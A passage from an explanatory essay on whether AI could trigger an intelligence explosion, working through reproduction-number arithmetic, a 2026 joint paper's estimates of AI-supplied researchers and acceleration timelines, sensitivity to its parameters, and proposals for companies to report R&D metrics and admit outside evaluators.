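Suppose a better model could raise research productivity by 10 per cent, but only 60 per cent of that gain gets past code review and other bottlenecks, and the next improvement is 5 per cent harder to find. The reproduction number is then 0.6 × 10 ÷ 5 = 1.2, so the gains grow from one round to the next. If slower review reduces the share to 40 per cent, the number falls to 0.8 and the gains fade. Buying more chips or hiring more people can speed up progress without changing this number, at least in Burtsev's simplest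 model. A company could therefore progress very quickly with a reproduction number below 1, or pass 1 before anyone noticed a change of pace.

Compounding also takes longer to show when development cycles are long. With a reproduction number of 1.2, an initial gain grows by at most a fifth each cycle, so it takes almost four cycles to double, or nearly two years if each cycle lasts six months.

Companies also learn from one another, as Hanson stressed. Suppose two similar companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains 0.4 from the other's improvements. The pair's number is 1.1, so their gains compound together, although neither company's would alone. Measuring only one company could miss this effect.

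### The joint paper of September 2026

Chan and Winter's 20 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth are also co-authors, and the group draws on their work on the returns to research. The group defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, a lower bar than Good's. They conclude that preliminary evidence suggests one is possible through better software alone, and that AI is on track to automate most AI R&D within a few years.

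Part of their case is the number of researchers that AI could supply. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a researcher's workday. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that AI as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's models. It also leaves no computing power for customers or for the extra researchers' experiments.

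Chan and colleagues take their estimates of the returns to research from Ho and Whitfill, whose values of r for three kinds of AI software range from 1.2 to 1.9. They average the underlying values of λ and β to get 1.40 and 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, when a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

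The value of λ deserves more suspicion than it gets. At 1.40, twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, although Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort among the reasons to expect less than twice as much. Keeping r the same but setting λ at 0.6 makes the acceleration much gentler. The starting pace is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is a doubling of efficiency about every 8.9 months instead of 4.5. These changes have the following effects:

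| λ and β | First doubling takes | Progress is ten times as fast after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 and 1.01, as published | 4.5 months | 17 months |
| 1.40 and 1.01 | 8.9 months | 34 months |
| 0.6 and 0.43 | 4.5 months | 37 months |
| 0.6 and 0.43 | 8.9 months | 73 months |

All four rows assume that AI does all the research and that no other bottleneck appears. If r is below 1, progress never becomes ten times as fast, and the 90 per cent ranges for two of the three kinds of software include values below 1. In the published version, software efficiency would become infinite less than two months after progress reached ten times its present pace. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down in the limit and may not apply to extremely large numbers of researchers.

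They also call the evidence on compute mixed, and say that nobody has data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks will hold back the rest. Training a leading model can take three months or more, though companies can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present pace after 2028. Training on checkable answers can make up for this in mathematics and code, but perhaps not in fields such as biology.

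Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are likely approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, in which each point of capability has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence. They also mention an extrapolation of METR's time horizons in which AI completes research projects lasting several months by mid-2028, but these horizons measure the length of tasks, not the pace of progress.

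AI companies could supply much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has said it will let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. The evaluators could check the company's figures against its internal records instead of relying on staff surveys or Claude's ratings of its own work.
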